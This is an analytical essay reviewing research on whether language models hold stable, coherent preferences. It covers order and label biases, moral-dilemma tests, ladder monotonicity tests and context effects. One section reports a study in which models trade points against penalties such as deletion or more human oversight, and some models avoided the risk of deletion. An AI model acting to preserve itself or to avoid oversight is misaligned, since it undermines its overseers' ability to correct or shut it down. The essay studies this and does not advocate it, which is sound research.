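Critics of *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika and colleagues, pointed to pairs of options whose order affected a model's choice more than their content did. The researchers replied that some models express indifference by favoring one letter when they have to answer "A" or "B". In a sample of pairs where the models had no strong preference, GPT-4o mostly answered "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly answered "B". Offered a car or $3,000, GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when offered $10,000, and the car in both orders when offered $1,000.

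The example shows that money and cars affect GPT-4o's answers, but not that GPT-4o is indifferent between a car and $3,000. In Huang's formula, a decisive model answers "A" in both orders whenever its preference is weaker than its habit, that is, when θ lies between −m and m. The model is indifferent only at the midpoint of that range, so it could mildly prefer the car to $3,000 and still pick "A" every time.

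Mazeika and colleagues' main evidence for the indifference explanation, which they call strong, is that averaging over both orders made their fitted utilities better at predicting choices in many models. But averaging reduces the effect of position whether or not the model was indifferent, so we should expect better predictions either way.

We could learn more by changing the amount of money in small steps. If GPT-4o picks "A" in both orders for every amount from $2,900 to $3,100, indifference is a natural explanation. But suppose it does so for every amount from $2,000 to $7,000, yet always picks $7,000 over $2,000 when choosing between them. It can't value the car exactly as much as both amounts if it prefers one amount to the other. Either the habit is overriding a preference, or the model has no settled ranking of cars against sums in that range.

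Buchanan and Foster suggest another check, which requires a model to give identical options the same probability. Any departure must come from position or label, because there is nothing to prefer. Researchers could measure this bias and then see how much better the other option must become before the model picks it. A habit that an extra $50 can overcome is little more than a tie-breaker, while one that takes $3,000 to overcome is overriding preferences that would matter to anyone relying on the ranking.

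It also helps to ask about the same options in a format without positions, such as a separate rating for each. Equal ratings would support indifference, while a higher rating for the car would suggest that position had hidden a preference. Offering "no preference" as an answer is less reliable, because GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries when Khan and colleagues offered it.

### What averaging over both orders can repair

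Averaging over both orders removes the false preference that an answering habit would otherwise create, which is an important protection for the ranking in *Utility Engineering*. If each outcome appears first and second equally often, a model that always answers "A" gives every outcome a share of 50%, so its habit cannot put lives in one country above lives in another.

Averaging over both orders cannot restore the strength of a preference that the habit has hidden. With θ = 0.1 and s = 0.1, a model without a habit would pick the kayak 73% of the time. With a habit of m = 0.2, the average is 61%, and with m = 0.5 it is only 51%, which nobody could tell from indifference with twenty answers. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) likewise says that averaging over positions once works only if the model strongly prefers one option. A choice against the habit is more informative because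 a strong preference probably produced it.

In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B chose between pairs of texts, seeing each pair in both orders. When it judged product descriptions it had written, position decided 72% of the pairs, compared with 26% for other descriptions. It chose its own description in 63% of all trials, but in 83% of the pairs where it made the same choice in both orders. Someone comparing the averages might therefore underestimate how much Llama liked its own descriptions. The 83% figure is also imperfect because it leaves out the pairs that position decided, which probably include the ones Llama found closest.

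If the habit is equally strong in every pair, averaging ranks the outcomes correctly, given enough answers, but brings them closer together, shrinking small gaps proportionally more than large ones. If the habit's strength varies from pair to pair, as it did for Llama, the distances between outcomes are even less reliable.

This matters most for exchange rates, such as the one between American and Japanese lives, because an exchange rate describes a tie, and position influences answers most when options are tied. Presenting each pair in both orders still locates the tie correctly if the habit favors each option equally. But the researchers estimate the tie by fitting curves to utilities, and uneven shrinkage can distort those curves. Mazeika and colleagues are therefore right that order effects don't refute their ranking, but they haven't shown that these effects reflect indifference. Their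 exchange rates are also more likely to be distorted than the top and bottom of their ranking.

### Asking about the same dilemmas in many forms

Huang's experiment measures stance and habit separately. It tests ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families in 23 configurations, which differ mainly in how much the model reasons before answering. Huang put 20 moral dilemmas to them in 1.35 million separate conversations. Each dilemma offers a choice between following a moral rule and breaking it for the greater good. The main analysis uses 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the other two.

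Huang first had the models rate how acceptable each course of action was, using 24 combinations of wording and scale. The model's stance on a dilemma, θ, is the difference between the average ratings of the two actions. Ratings from the different forms agreed well. The typical spread between forms ranged from 0.10 to 0.21 across configurations, while each configuration's stances on different dilemmas spanned 1.35 to 1.98 points out of a possible 2. The yes-no biases in the same models reached 0.9.

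On a dilemma set in Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash's answer favored breaking the rule with a score of 0.99, while the other models averaged −0.67. Its answers still favored breaking the rule when the scale was reversed and when it could respond in its own words. A habit of giving high numbers can't explain this, because the model gave low numbers on the reversed scale.

Huang asked half the yes-no questions about whether the model approved of an action and half about whether it opposed one. Huang also varied whether the model was told to answer "yes or no" or "no or yes", which separates a pull toward a word from a pull toward its position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91 on the "yes or no" questions, where a negative number means a pull toward "no". Reversing the two words reduced this to about −0.49. The pull toward the word "no" is half the sum of the two figures, −0.70,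 and the pull toward whichever word came last is half the difference, −0.21.

Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. The model might have to answer "A" for yes and "B" for no, or the reverse, with the labels in either order. This can reveal a bias toward the affirmative verdict, whatever its label. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning would have passed the usual check, since its bias on the ordinary yes-no questions was −0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. With neutral labels, however, its bias was 0.42, meaning it was 42 percentage points more likely to endorse an action when endorsing it meant answering in the affirmative. The bias appeared with every set of labels Huang tried, and more reasoning reduced it only to 0.22.

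A yes-no question can miss this because the word "yes" always comes with the affirmative verdict, so a pull toward one could cancel out a pull away from the other. But the finding depends partly on the words "approve" and "oppose". When Huang replaced them with two full questions, one recommending each course of action, Luna's pull fell to between 0.07 and 0.13 and was no longer clearly different from zero. It may therefore not be a general pull toward affirmative answers.

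Small biases can also mean very different things, as three configurations show:

| Configuration | Why the bias looked small |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | Its fitted word habit was close to zero, although 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning | Only three dilemmas were close calls, and the fit suggests two large habits pulling in opposite directions |
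| Claude Opus 5, maximum reasoning | It was so decisive that even a sizable habit would have changed few answers |

Only the first is good evidence that a model has little or no word habit, and even there Huang cannot rule out a modest one. Reasoning reduced some habits more than others. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the highest level of reasoning nearly eliminated the pull toward a position, but the pull toward a word remained.

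In the last part of the experiment, the models stated a decision in their own words instead of picking from options. Two other models then recorded which course of action each answer supported. They agreed on 99.3% of the answers and never recorded opposite decisions. Of all the answers, 97.5% committed to one course. Huang compared these decisions with the ratings for 21 of the configurations and found a median correlation of 0.87. The decisions matched equally well with z, the stance measured by the yes-no questions after answering habits are canceled out.

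This is strong evidence that the models' answers contain something stable besides the habits. Each answer came from a new conversation, so the consistency can't come from models copying their earlier answers. However, two correlated methods rank the dilemmas similarly but could still disagree about which way a model leans on a close one. The dilemmas are also well known, so the models may have learned typical answers to them in training. Finally, judging an action acceptable is different from wanting it to happen, even if the judgment is stable.

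### Shifts created by the scoring

Sometimes a model's score changes even though its answer stays the same. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six sets of questions with correct answers, using twelve versions of the instructions. They scored the multiple-choice questions in two ways. The traditional method takes the answer from a fixed list that the model gives the highest probability, even if the model would have written something else. The other method lets the model write its answer and has another model judge whether it is correct.

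With the traditional scoring method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across twelve versions of the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With a judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Rankings of the four open models also became more consistent across versions, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring.

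Some sensitivity remained. In samples of answers that people checked, a model was right under all twelve versions or wrong under all of them on 73% of questions, but on only 52% of the hardest science questions. Average accuracy can stay almost constant while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Since these questions have correct answers, we can't use these results to judge how stable a model's preferences are.

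Huang found that scoring can also distort tests of preferences. The program that read the yes-no answers rejected 2,400 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at maximum reasoning, about a third of the total. All but one were readable, and the model had only emphasized its answer and added a period. The program also rejected more answers on dilemmas where the model's stance was weak, so discarding them would leave an unrepresentative set of clearer cases. A critic who finds a large shift should therefore read some raw answers before drawing conclusions about the model.

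### Preferences created by the presentation

In the case Oh and Demberg investigated, the supposed preferences came largely from the design of the experiment. Takemoto had given models thousands of scenarios in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must kill one of two groups. He reported that models had preferences about whom to save, some of them similar to people's. Oh and Demberg repeated the experiment with Llama 2 7B and got almost identical results. But when they changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all the model's preferences reversed, because it now chose "(B)" almost every time it gave a valid answer.

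A model that always chooses the same label should show no preferences. It seemed to have some because Takemoto's program had distributed the options unevenly between the two labels. In scenarios that pitted a larger group against a smaller one, saving the larger group was "Case 1" about 75% of the time, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would appear to prefer saving more lives. Uneven labeling would also make it appear to prefer pets to people. The program gave passengers and pedestrians fixed labels, so always choosing the same label would look like a perfect preference for one of them.

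When Oh and Demberg balanced the options, most of the preferences of two small OLMo models disappeared. The two models chose "Case 2" 99% and 96% of the time. Larger models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, still showed fairly consistent preferences on several questions, though many differed from those Takemoto had reported. Llama 3.1 70B chose the two labels about equally often, but 19% of its answers changed when the scenarios swapped places, and 37% when only the labels did.

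Some of those changes would have happened anyway, because the models' answers were partly random, and the researchers didn't subtract the rate at which answers change when the question stays the same. Still, Oh and Demberg infer that the models cannot reliably weigh conflicting moral values. The models answered accurately under various wordings when a scenario involved no conflict, which they take to mean that the models are competent only in simple cases. Huang's formula offers a milder explanation, that the models have the same answering habits throughout but a dilemma brings them closer to a tie between the options. To decide between these explanations, we would need a separate measure of each model's stance, which Oh and Demberg didn't collect.

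Oh and Demberg's result is compatible with Huang's. Huang found a stance that survived changes of format in recent models, while Oh and Demberg found that some earlier and smaller models had little of a stance left once the options were balanced. No one could have predicted either result from the size of the shift alone.

### How survey researchers deal with people's habits

Huang starts with a lesson from survey research, that a recorded answer depends on both the respondent and the questionnaire. People tend to agree with statements, for example, so researchers often word half their statements in the opposite direction. Suppose a woman agrees that the government should spend more on health, and also agrees that it should spend less. Her first answer supports higher spending and her second opposes it, so p₊ is 1, p₋ is 0, and z is 0. If she agrees with the first statement and disagrees with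 the second, z is 1, and we have evidence of an opinion.

People also favor options in certain positions. Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin reported in 1987 that people who chose the most important qualities for a child from a printed list were more likely to pick those near the top. Researchers can vary the order from one person to the next so that no quality benefits overall. Some American states do the same with candidates' names on ballots because voters' preferences ought to decide the election. It would be odd to conclude from ballot order effects that voters have no preferences.

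This practice supports the defender's claim that a response bias and a real opinion can coexist. It also shows that the defender must next correct for the bias and report what remains. This is easier with models than with people in one respect, because a model can answer both versions of a question in separate conversations, which lets researchers correct that model's own answers. Survey researchers often give each version to a different group, which corrects the population average without showing what any one person thinks.

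Survey researchers also don't try to correct every answering habit. If someone ticks the same box all the way down a page, researchers often discard the questionnaire. They don't conclude that the person has no opinions, but they don't estimate any from those answers. Similarly, if an OLMo model chooses "Case 2" 99% of the time, we should not use those choices to estimate its preferences or to conclude that it has none.

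## Whether choices respond to changes that should matter

A model's stance could stay the same when the options are swapped and still not depend on what the options offer. If a model wants cleaner beaches, reordering the options should not change its choices, but promising a cleaner beach under one option should make it more likely to choose that option.

### Why a good fit on a fixed list is weak evidence

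A program that always picks the option with more letters would score very well under the procedure in *Utility Engineering*. Its choices would never form a cycle, and the fitted utilities would predict almost every held-out pair, since each held-out pair only recombines outcomes already on the list. But those utilities would only track the length of each phrase. To detect this, we would have to edit an outcome and notice that the program picks "a thousand paper cuts" over "ten paper cuts".

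Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, turn this idea into a test. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer A+ to B, where A+ has more of whatever makes A attractive. A model that picks A+ over A, A over B, and B over A+ has circular preferences, and Goldstein's money pump would work on it. A ranking fitted to a fixed list of options can miss this circularity because the list does not include A+.

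### A hundred ladders

The researchers took outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, forming a seven-step ladder with the original in the middle. Their prompt gave the example of a generator that ranges from poor to excellent. People and GPT-5.5 then checked the ladders, and 100 of 146 remained.

Each step of a ladder then competed with the same 30 comparison statements, twenty times each, half in either order. The win rates of the seven steps against one statement make a curve, so each model produced 3,000 curves. A curve passes the main test, strict monotonicity, if the win rate never falls from one step to the next. Ajayi and colleagues illustrate this with two curves:

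| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First curve | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 75% | 90% | Pass |
| Second curve | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 48% | 75% | 90% | Fail |

The second curve fails because of a two-point dip at step 5, although the model clearly responds to the improvement overall. With twenty answers per step, one changed answer moves a win rate by five points, which is enough to make a curve fail.

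On average, 59.5% of curves passed. The table shows the models tested with reasoning both off and on, along with the share of curves that had a statistically significant upward trend:

| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on | Upward trend, off | Upward trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
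| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised the pass rate in five of the six, with the largest gain in the smallest GPT-5.4 model. Size helped less reliably. Mini beat the larger standard model in both settings, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model without a reasoning mode, scored 60.0%. This counts against Mazeika and colleagues' finding that preferences become more coherent as models become more capable, although three sizes from one family are weak evidence for a general rule.

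The models did much better when choosing between two steps of the same ladder, picking the better one 97% of the time. They can therefore distinguish better versions from worse ones, but their choices don't always reflect the difference when the alternative comes from outside the ladder.

### What the softer measures add

Ajayi and colleagues also measured how closely each curve resembles a perfectly orderly one. For the second curve above, the closest orderly curve replaces both 50% and 48% with 49% and accounts for more than 99.9% of the variation. The average across models was 93%. A curve that falls steadily also gets a perfect score, so this measure should be read alongside the trend test.

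In a further test, the researchers fitted a formula to 80% of the pairings and used it to predict the rest. Given one answer in which the ladder statement won and one in which it lost, the formula assigned the higher probability to the win 92% of the time, compared with 66% when the researchers shuffled the steps. A statement's place on its ladder therefore helps predict what the model will choose.

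The strict test can also be too lenient, because a flat curve passes. If we count both orders, the program that always answers "A" would pick each option exactly half the time at every step and score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate in the table and the lowest share of upward trends, so at least 22% of its curves passed without a clear rise. Some flat curves are sensible, since even the best coffee mug should not beat a cure for cancer. But reasoning lowered the share of upward trends in all six models, so flatter curves may explain part of the gain in orderliness.

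### What a dip can mean

Some dips are probably noise. If a respondent's true chances of picking the ladder statement followed the first curve exactly, and the twenty answers at each step varied independently, the observed curve would pass only about 40% of the time.

Ajayi and colleagues doubt that noise explains the dips, partly because the models answered decisively, with win rates near 0% or 100%. But they ran the models at temperature 0, the least random setting, so a slip in an option's probability from 51% to 49% could look like a complete reversal, as in the voting game. They also argue that noise would be spread evenly across subjects, whereas the dips were clustered. With reasoning off, 68% of curves about life and species passed, compared with 38% of those about personal freedom. But noise would also be uneven if some subjects produce more close calls than others. The categories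 are also small, with four ladders on life and species, three on personal freedom and one on religion.

The ladders may be flawed. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to check whether each step changed only the intended feature, and only nine of the 146 ladders passed completely. They dropped the 22 with strong evidence of a flaw and kept the undecided ones that passed their other checks, so at least 91 of the final 100 were undecided. A step that improves a policy but also changes who pays for it could lower a model's win rate for a good reason.

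If stronger steps on a ladder also use more words, part of the curve's rise could come from length alone. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) inferred how much models would pay for hotel features. A longer description of the harbor view nearly doubled the price implied by Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers and more than quadrupled the prices for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, though the fuller description might have suggested a better view. Researchers could check for an effect of length by writing stronger steps that are no longer than the weaker ones.

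### Raising the stakes for the model itself

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, varied how much a model stood to lose. They described a game in which the model picks 1, 2 or 3, scores that many points, and aims to score as many as possible. Picking 3 also brings a penalty, such as less computing power, more human oversight or deletion, whose intensity ranges from 0 to 10. Another version rewarded the model with free time for picking 2. They tested eight models with six kinds of stake, making 48 combinations, and collected 50 answers at each intensity for each combination.

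Intensity had a statistically significant effect on the choices in 23 combinations. The researchers classed only five combinations as coherent trade-offs, 17 as weak ones and 26 as no trade-off, but their criteria are strict. GPT-4o's choices shifted by 90 percentage points as the restrictions on its capabilities grew, and the researchers still called this weak because the shift wasn't smooth. As with the ladders, a model can respond strongly to what is at stake and still fail because of a few dips in its response.

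An absence of trade-offs is also hard to interpret, because the prompt states the goal of the game and a model that always picks 3 may just be following instructions. An orderly response doesn't prove that the penalty matters to the model either. Two models switched cleanly: Claude Opus 4.1 took the third point only when there was no risk of deletion, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it until the risk reached 50%. But Sonnet accepted a 40% chance of deletion for one extra point, which suggests that it either cared very little about deletion or didn't treat the threat as real.

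A model might also avoid deletion only to keep earning points. To test this, Mikaelson and colleagues told the models that it was the final round, which should remove that motive. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices stayed much the same, while other models became less averse to penalties in some cases and more averse in others. The motive therefore doesn't explain the results as a whole.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that the values models express do not rise or fall steadily as, for example, economic pressure increases. This need not be incoherent, since a person might become more ambitious under mild pressure and less ambitious under severe pressure. It is fair to require a steady rise only when what increases is something the respondent supposedly wants.

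### Ranking moral wrongs

Wasson and colleagues tested whether models' moral choices fit any ranking. Five models judged which of two acts was worse, where each act violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical well-being. The researchers used six sets of acts of varying severity and presented each set to each model in two orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so random sampling could not add noise to the results.

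| Standard | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| One ranking predicts the more likely answer for every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, with at least 90% probability for every pair | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of rankings reproduces the probabilities | 13 of 60 |

The first result is better than it may look. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and a model that chose at random within each pair would give verdicts that fit a single ranking only 0.24% of the time.

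However, reversing the order of the acts changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, harm to physical well-being went from the worst violation to the second least bad. If the pairs happened to list the principles in a consistent order, a model that always picked the first act would appear to have a perfect ranking, and reversing the pairs would reverse that ranking.

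People seem to do much better. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, all 28 participants made choices consistent with both a single noisy ranking and a mixture of rankings. Their choices fit poorly only with the stricter standard, which allows few errors. But this study used statistical tests that allow for sampling error in repeated choices, while Wasson and colleagues applied their standards to exact probabilities.

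Pooling makes the comparison even less fair. Experimenters have to combine a person's repeated answers to estimate probabilities, which can hide circular preferences. Suppose someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A 90% of the time in one session, and makes the opposite choices 90% of the time in the next. The average is 50% for every pair, which fits a mixture of rankings perfectly. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's twelve sets, four of the five models met both the single-ranking and the mixture standards. All four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people do, but none of the averaged rankings matched any of the individual sets. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap between people and models would remain if researchers treated both groups' answers the same way.

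Other research also suggests that circular choices are fairly rare in people. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* describes such choices as relatively scarce across several datasets. But the count depends on the test. In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a commentary on a brain study of the same name, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) objected that the study's index of circularity was not based on a model of choice. They reclassified the participants using two standard tests. People's choices can also become circular under certain conditions, as a third of participants' did when they compared sound systems with made-up features.

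### Prices on someone else's behalf

A change in price should also matter to a choice, and its size can be measured exactly. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a short description of a person's tastes and asked what that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another.

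The two kinds of answer should agree. Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay up to $300 for a flight listed at $250, and up to $420 for one listed at $400. The first flight is $50 below the person's limit and the second is $20 below, so the second would have to become $30 cheaper to be equally attractive. If the model instead answers that the second could cost $10 more and be equally attractive, its answers differ by $40 and lead to different recommendations.

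No model's answers fit a single stable set of values throughout. The best-fitting values were still off by 2% to 6% of the listed price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels. In 2% to 13% of comparisons, depending on the model, the two methods clearly favored different offers.

These are estimates of another person's wishes, so they are weak evidence about any goals the model itself has. A travel agent with firm goals could make the same mistakes about a client. Ford and colleagues collected no human data, but they suggest asking people the same questions to see whether people or models answer less consistently. People may also be inconsistent. In Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, the average value people stated for a long shot was nearly three times the value implied by their choices.

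### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The best-known case of people failing to respond to a relevant change comes from contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for something without a market price. Exxon hired researchers to test the method because it expected officials to use such surveys to calculate damages from the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to prevent the deaths of 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory birds. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88.

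Economists describe such results with a scope elasticity, the percentage change in what people would pay for each 1% change in the quantity. Between the smallest and largest numbers of birds, the elasticity is ln(88/80)/ln(100), or about 0.02. *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (Lopes and Kipperberg, 2020) reports that some economists accept any elasticity clearly above zero, while others suggest a minimum of 0.2 or 0.5. At an elasticity of 0.2, people who would pay $80 for 2,000 birds would pay about $200 for 200,000.

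The bird study is an extreme case. *Contingent Valuation Surveys* counts more than 30 tests that compared separate groups, in reply to critics who said there were few. Many later surveys have found that people offer more money for more of a good. A 2011 meta-analysis by Elena Ojea and Maria Loureiro found that people respond more to quantity when the survey gives it as an absolute number. In Lopes and Kipperberg's own survey, Norwegians offered an average of 1,869 kroner to prevent a very large oil spill and 1,086 to prevent a small one, but no other difference between the four sizes of spill was statistically significant.

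Asking the same person about both quantities doesn't always make their answers more sensitive to quantity. *Internal and external scope in willingness-to-pay estimates for threatened and endangered wildlife* (1999) found that separate groups offered significantly more for the larger good, but that people asked about both goods did not.

Lopes and Kipperberg list 13 explanations for insensitivity to quantity. People may gain less from each additional unit, have a fixed amount to spend on good causes, or doubt that the larger program would work. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch proposed in 1992 that people are paying for moral satisfaction, which a small rescue can provide as well as a large one. If so, the respondents have a goal, but researchers have misidentified it. Lopes and Kipperberg conclude that insensitivity to quantity is not enough to dismiss a survey. A defender of attributing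 goals to language models would make a similar argument about a model's answers.

Models can be similarly insensitive to quantity. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) asked ten models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose various sums. In the nine trained beyond text prediction, the strength of the rating grew roughly as the sum raised to a power between 0.01 and 0.37. This power works like a scope elasticity, so making a win ten times larger multiplied the rating by between barely more than 1 and about 2.3. We shouldn't read much into the resemblance to the bird study, because ratings have a ceiling and payments mostly don't.

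### Whether people would pass the ladder test

No one has run the ladder test on people. Ajayi and colleagues collected no human data, and repeating the test exactly with people would be impractical because a single ladder takes 4,200 answers, or almost twelve hours for one person at ten seconds per answer.

People would probably do well when comparing two steps of the same ladder, since they almost never choose a plainly worse option. When comparing each step with unrelated outcomes, they would probably produce many dips. People's answers vary most when two options are about equally attractive, and Ford and colleagues note that circular choices are concentrated there too. Even the averages in the bird study dip from $80 to $78 before rising to $88, so they would fail a strict three-step test.

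Ajayi and colleagues expect a coherent respondent to pass on nearly 100% of curves, and they advise skepticism about models' values until models reach that level. People would very likely fall short of that standard, so failing to meet it can't show that a respondent lacks goals. But a defender can't assume that people would do as badly as GPT-5.4 Nano did without reasoning. To find out, researchers could give people and models a shorter version of the test, with three or four steps and a few comparison statements. They could collect the same number of answers from each and spread the human sessions over several days.

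## Whether one set of preferences holds across contexts and personas

Lichtenstein and Slovic could press students to reconcile their prices with their choices because the same person had given both answers and stood to lose money by sticking to them. We treat human framing effects as shifts within one continuing person and attribute the goal to that person. It is less clear who would have a language model's goals. The same model can write a news article for one user while it writes a Reddit post for another, and neither conversation has access to the other.

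The parity argument compares the differences between a model's answers in different settings to a person's framing effects. That comparison is reasonable if the answers all come from a single bearer of goals. If they come from several, the differences are more like a disagreement between people.

### The same choices in five kinds of writing

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues varied the deployment context across more than 1.2 million choices by five models. They put each question between two added lines. One identified the piece to be written as a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. The other instructed the model to write that piece and state which option it preferred. A neutral version contained only the question. The model could reason for several hundred words before it chose.

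In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, including which has "better vibes" and which has a higher life expectancy. The researchers tested whether a model's choices on each trait differed between each pair of contexts by more than chance. They repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with reworded instructions and at different temperatures (levels of randomness).

| What changed | Comparisons with a significant shift in Llama 3.3 70B |
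|---|---|
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Wording of the instructions | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

Temperature had no detectable effect and rewording had little, since a test of this kind flags about 5% of comparisons even when nothing has changed. When the context changed, the test flagged 37% of comparisons across all five models, from 25% for Llama 3.1 8B to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

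The shifts were significant but modest. In Llama 3.3 70B, a new context moved a country by about one place out of 15 on matters of taste, while new wording moved it about a third of a place. All five models ranked countries of the Global South higher than usual in vlog scripts, and countries of the Global North higher than usual when they answered the bare question. The bare question, which most research on models' preferences has relied on, is therefore also a context that affects the answers.

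The smallest model shifted least and Claude shifted most, but the number of significant shifts partly measures how consistently a model answers within each context, because erratic answers make shifts harder to detect. When Trhlik and colleagues stopped Llama 3.3 70B from reasoning, its answers became more consistent when the options swapped places, and the number of significant shifts rose from 22 to 41. The counts therefore don't establish that more capable models have less stable preferences. The Llama result also shows that written reasoning did not create the context effect.

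### A saved life in a school essay

The second experiment repeated *Utility Engineering* with 50 outcomes and compared every pair of outcomes in every context. The overall order hardly changed. Rankings from two contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, and nuclear war and mass extinction stayed near the bottom. Even so, 60.8% of outcomes had a significantly different rank in at least one pair of contexts. Each outcome had ten chances to shift, one for each pair of contexts. Across all these comparisons, 21.9% showed a significant shift, and the average move was 2.5 places out of 50.

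Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the most troubling case. In one outcome on the list, someone prevents an AI system from replicating and modifying itself. Seven other outcomes each averted one death, each in a different region of the world.

| What Claude was writing | Regions where stopping the AI ranked above averting a death |
|---|---|
| School essay | 6 of 7 |
| Vlog script | 2 of 7 |
| News article, Reddit post or bare question | 0 of 7 |

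The six reversals are not independent. If the seven deaths were ranked close together, a modest change could have moved the AI outcome past most of them at once. In Claude's rankings, outcomes about human life moved an average of 2.9 places between two contexts, while outcomes about AI moved 1.3. The human lives kept almost the same order among themselves. So the essay may have mostly lowered the rank of a single life and changed Claude's view of self-modifying AI very little.

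A defender of the goal attribution could say that an essay calls for general arguments, which favor removing a danger to everyone over preventing one death. Claude would then want the same things throughout and choose whatever makes the better essay. That would save the goal attribution, but it would not help a safety tester, who would have asked the bare question and predicted zero regions out of seven.

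The Reddit results are easier to attribute to style. In Reddit posts, Claude ranked debts higher than it did elsewhere and viewed a crash in the American housing market more favorably. Jokes and contrarian opinions do well on Reddit, and it seems more likely that Claude was imitating them than that it wants to owe money only there.

Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate a change in what the model prefers from a change in what it infers the user expects. To do so, researchers could let the model finish the essay, then ask it outside the essay which outcome it would bring about if the choice were real. They could also ask it to predict what a typical student would write. The task explains the shift if the answers outside the essay agree across contexts and the predictions account for the differences between essays, but not if those answers differ as much as the essays did.

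### Why the exchange rates are hard to compare with people's

The researchers measured exchange rates by setting the utility of "no change" to zero in every context and dividing the utility of one outcome by the utility of another. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest, and for Claude it was 3.68 times the smallest.

Two contexts in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* typically differ by a factor of 1.55. That figure is fairer to compare with the gap between people's selling and buying prices than 2.47, the factor between the highest and lowest of the five contexts. People's selling prices are often several times their buying prices, but that gap compares only two conditions, and the largest and smallest of five values will usually lie further apart than two chosen at random. Suppose that one outcome is worth 1, 1.3, 1.6, 2 and 2.5 times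 as much as another in the five contexts. The extremes differ by a factor of 2.5, but two contexts typically differ by a factor of about 1.6.

The units also differ. When a person asks three times as much for a mug as she would pay for it, the ratio compares dollar amounts, whereas the model's ratio compares utilities. Suppose a model gives $1 million a utility of 1 and $100 million a utility of 1.5, and gives a saved life 0.9 in one context and 1.7 in another. The life's utility rises by a factor of 1.89, which is the median shift Trhlik and colleagues found between lives and money. But its dollar equivalent rises from less than $1 million to more than $100 million. The researchers describe the 1.89 as a near doubling of a life's monetary value, which would be correct only if utility rose in proportion to money.

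The 2.47 figure may also be too high. Five noisy estimates would differ somewhat even if context had no effect, and a ratio becomes unstable when the outcome in its denominator is valued only slightly above no change. We therefore can't use the figure to decide whether models' trade-offs are more or less stable than people's. To compare them, researchers would have to ask both for dollar amounts for the same goods in the same contexts.

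### How several orderings can look like a contradiction

A model can be perfectly consistent in every context and still look incoherent when someone pools its answers. Suppose it ranks three outcomes like this:

| Context | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| News article | A, B, C |
| Reddit post | B, C, A |
| School essay | C, A, B |

If each context supplies a third of the answers, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. The pooled choices form a cycle, as Goldstein's mixed rankings did. Condorcet described the same paradox in voting in 1785. The cycle requires at least three orderings, because with only two, the pooled choices follow the more common one.

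Chawla and Thompson looked for mixtures like this where the context stays the same. They had seven open models compare 50 jokes, 50 people whom a runaway car might hit, 50 American cities by population, and 50 radioactive isotopes by half-life. In a simple ranking with noise, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A should beat C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule too often for chance to explain, even with the wording and the order of the options held fixed. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman before the athlete.

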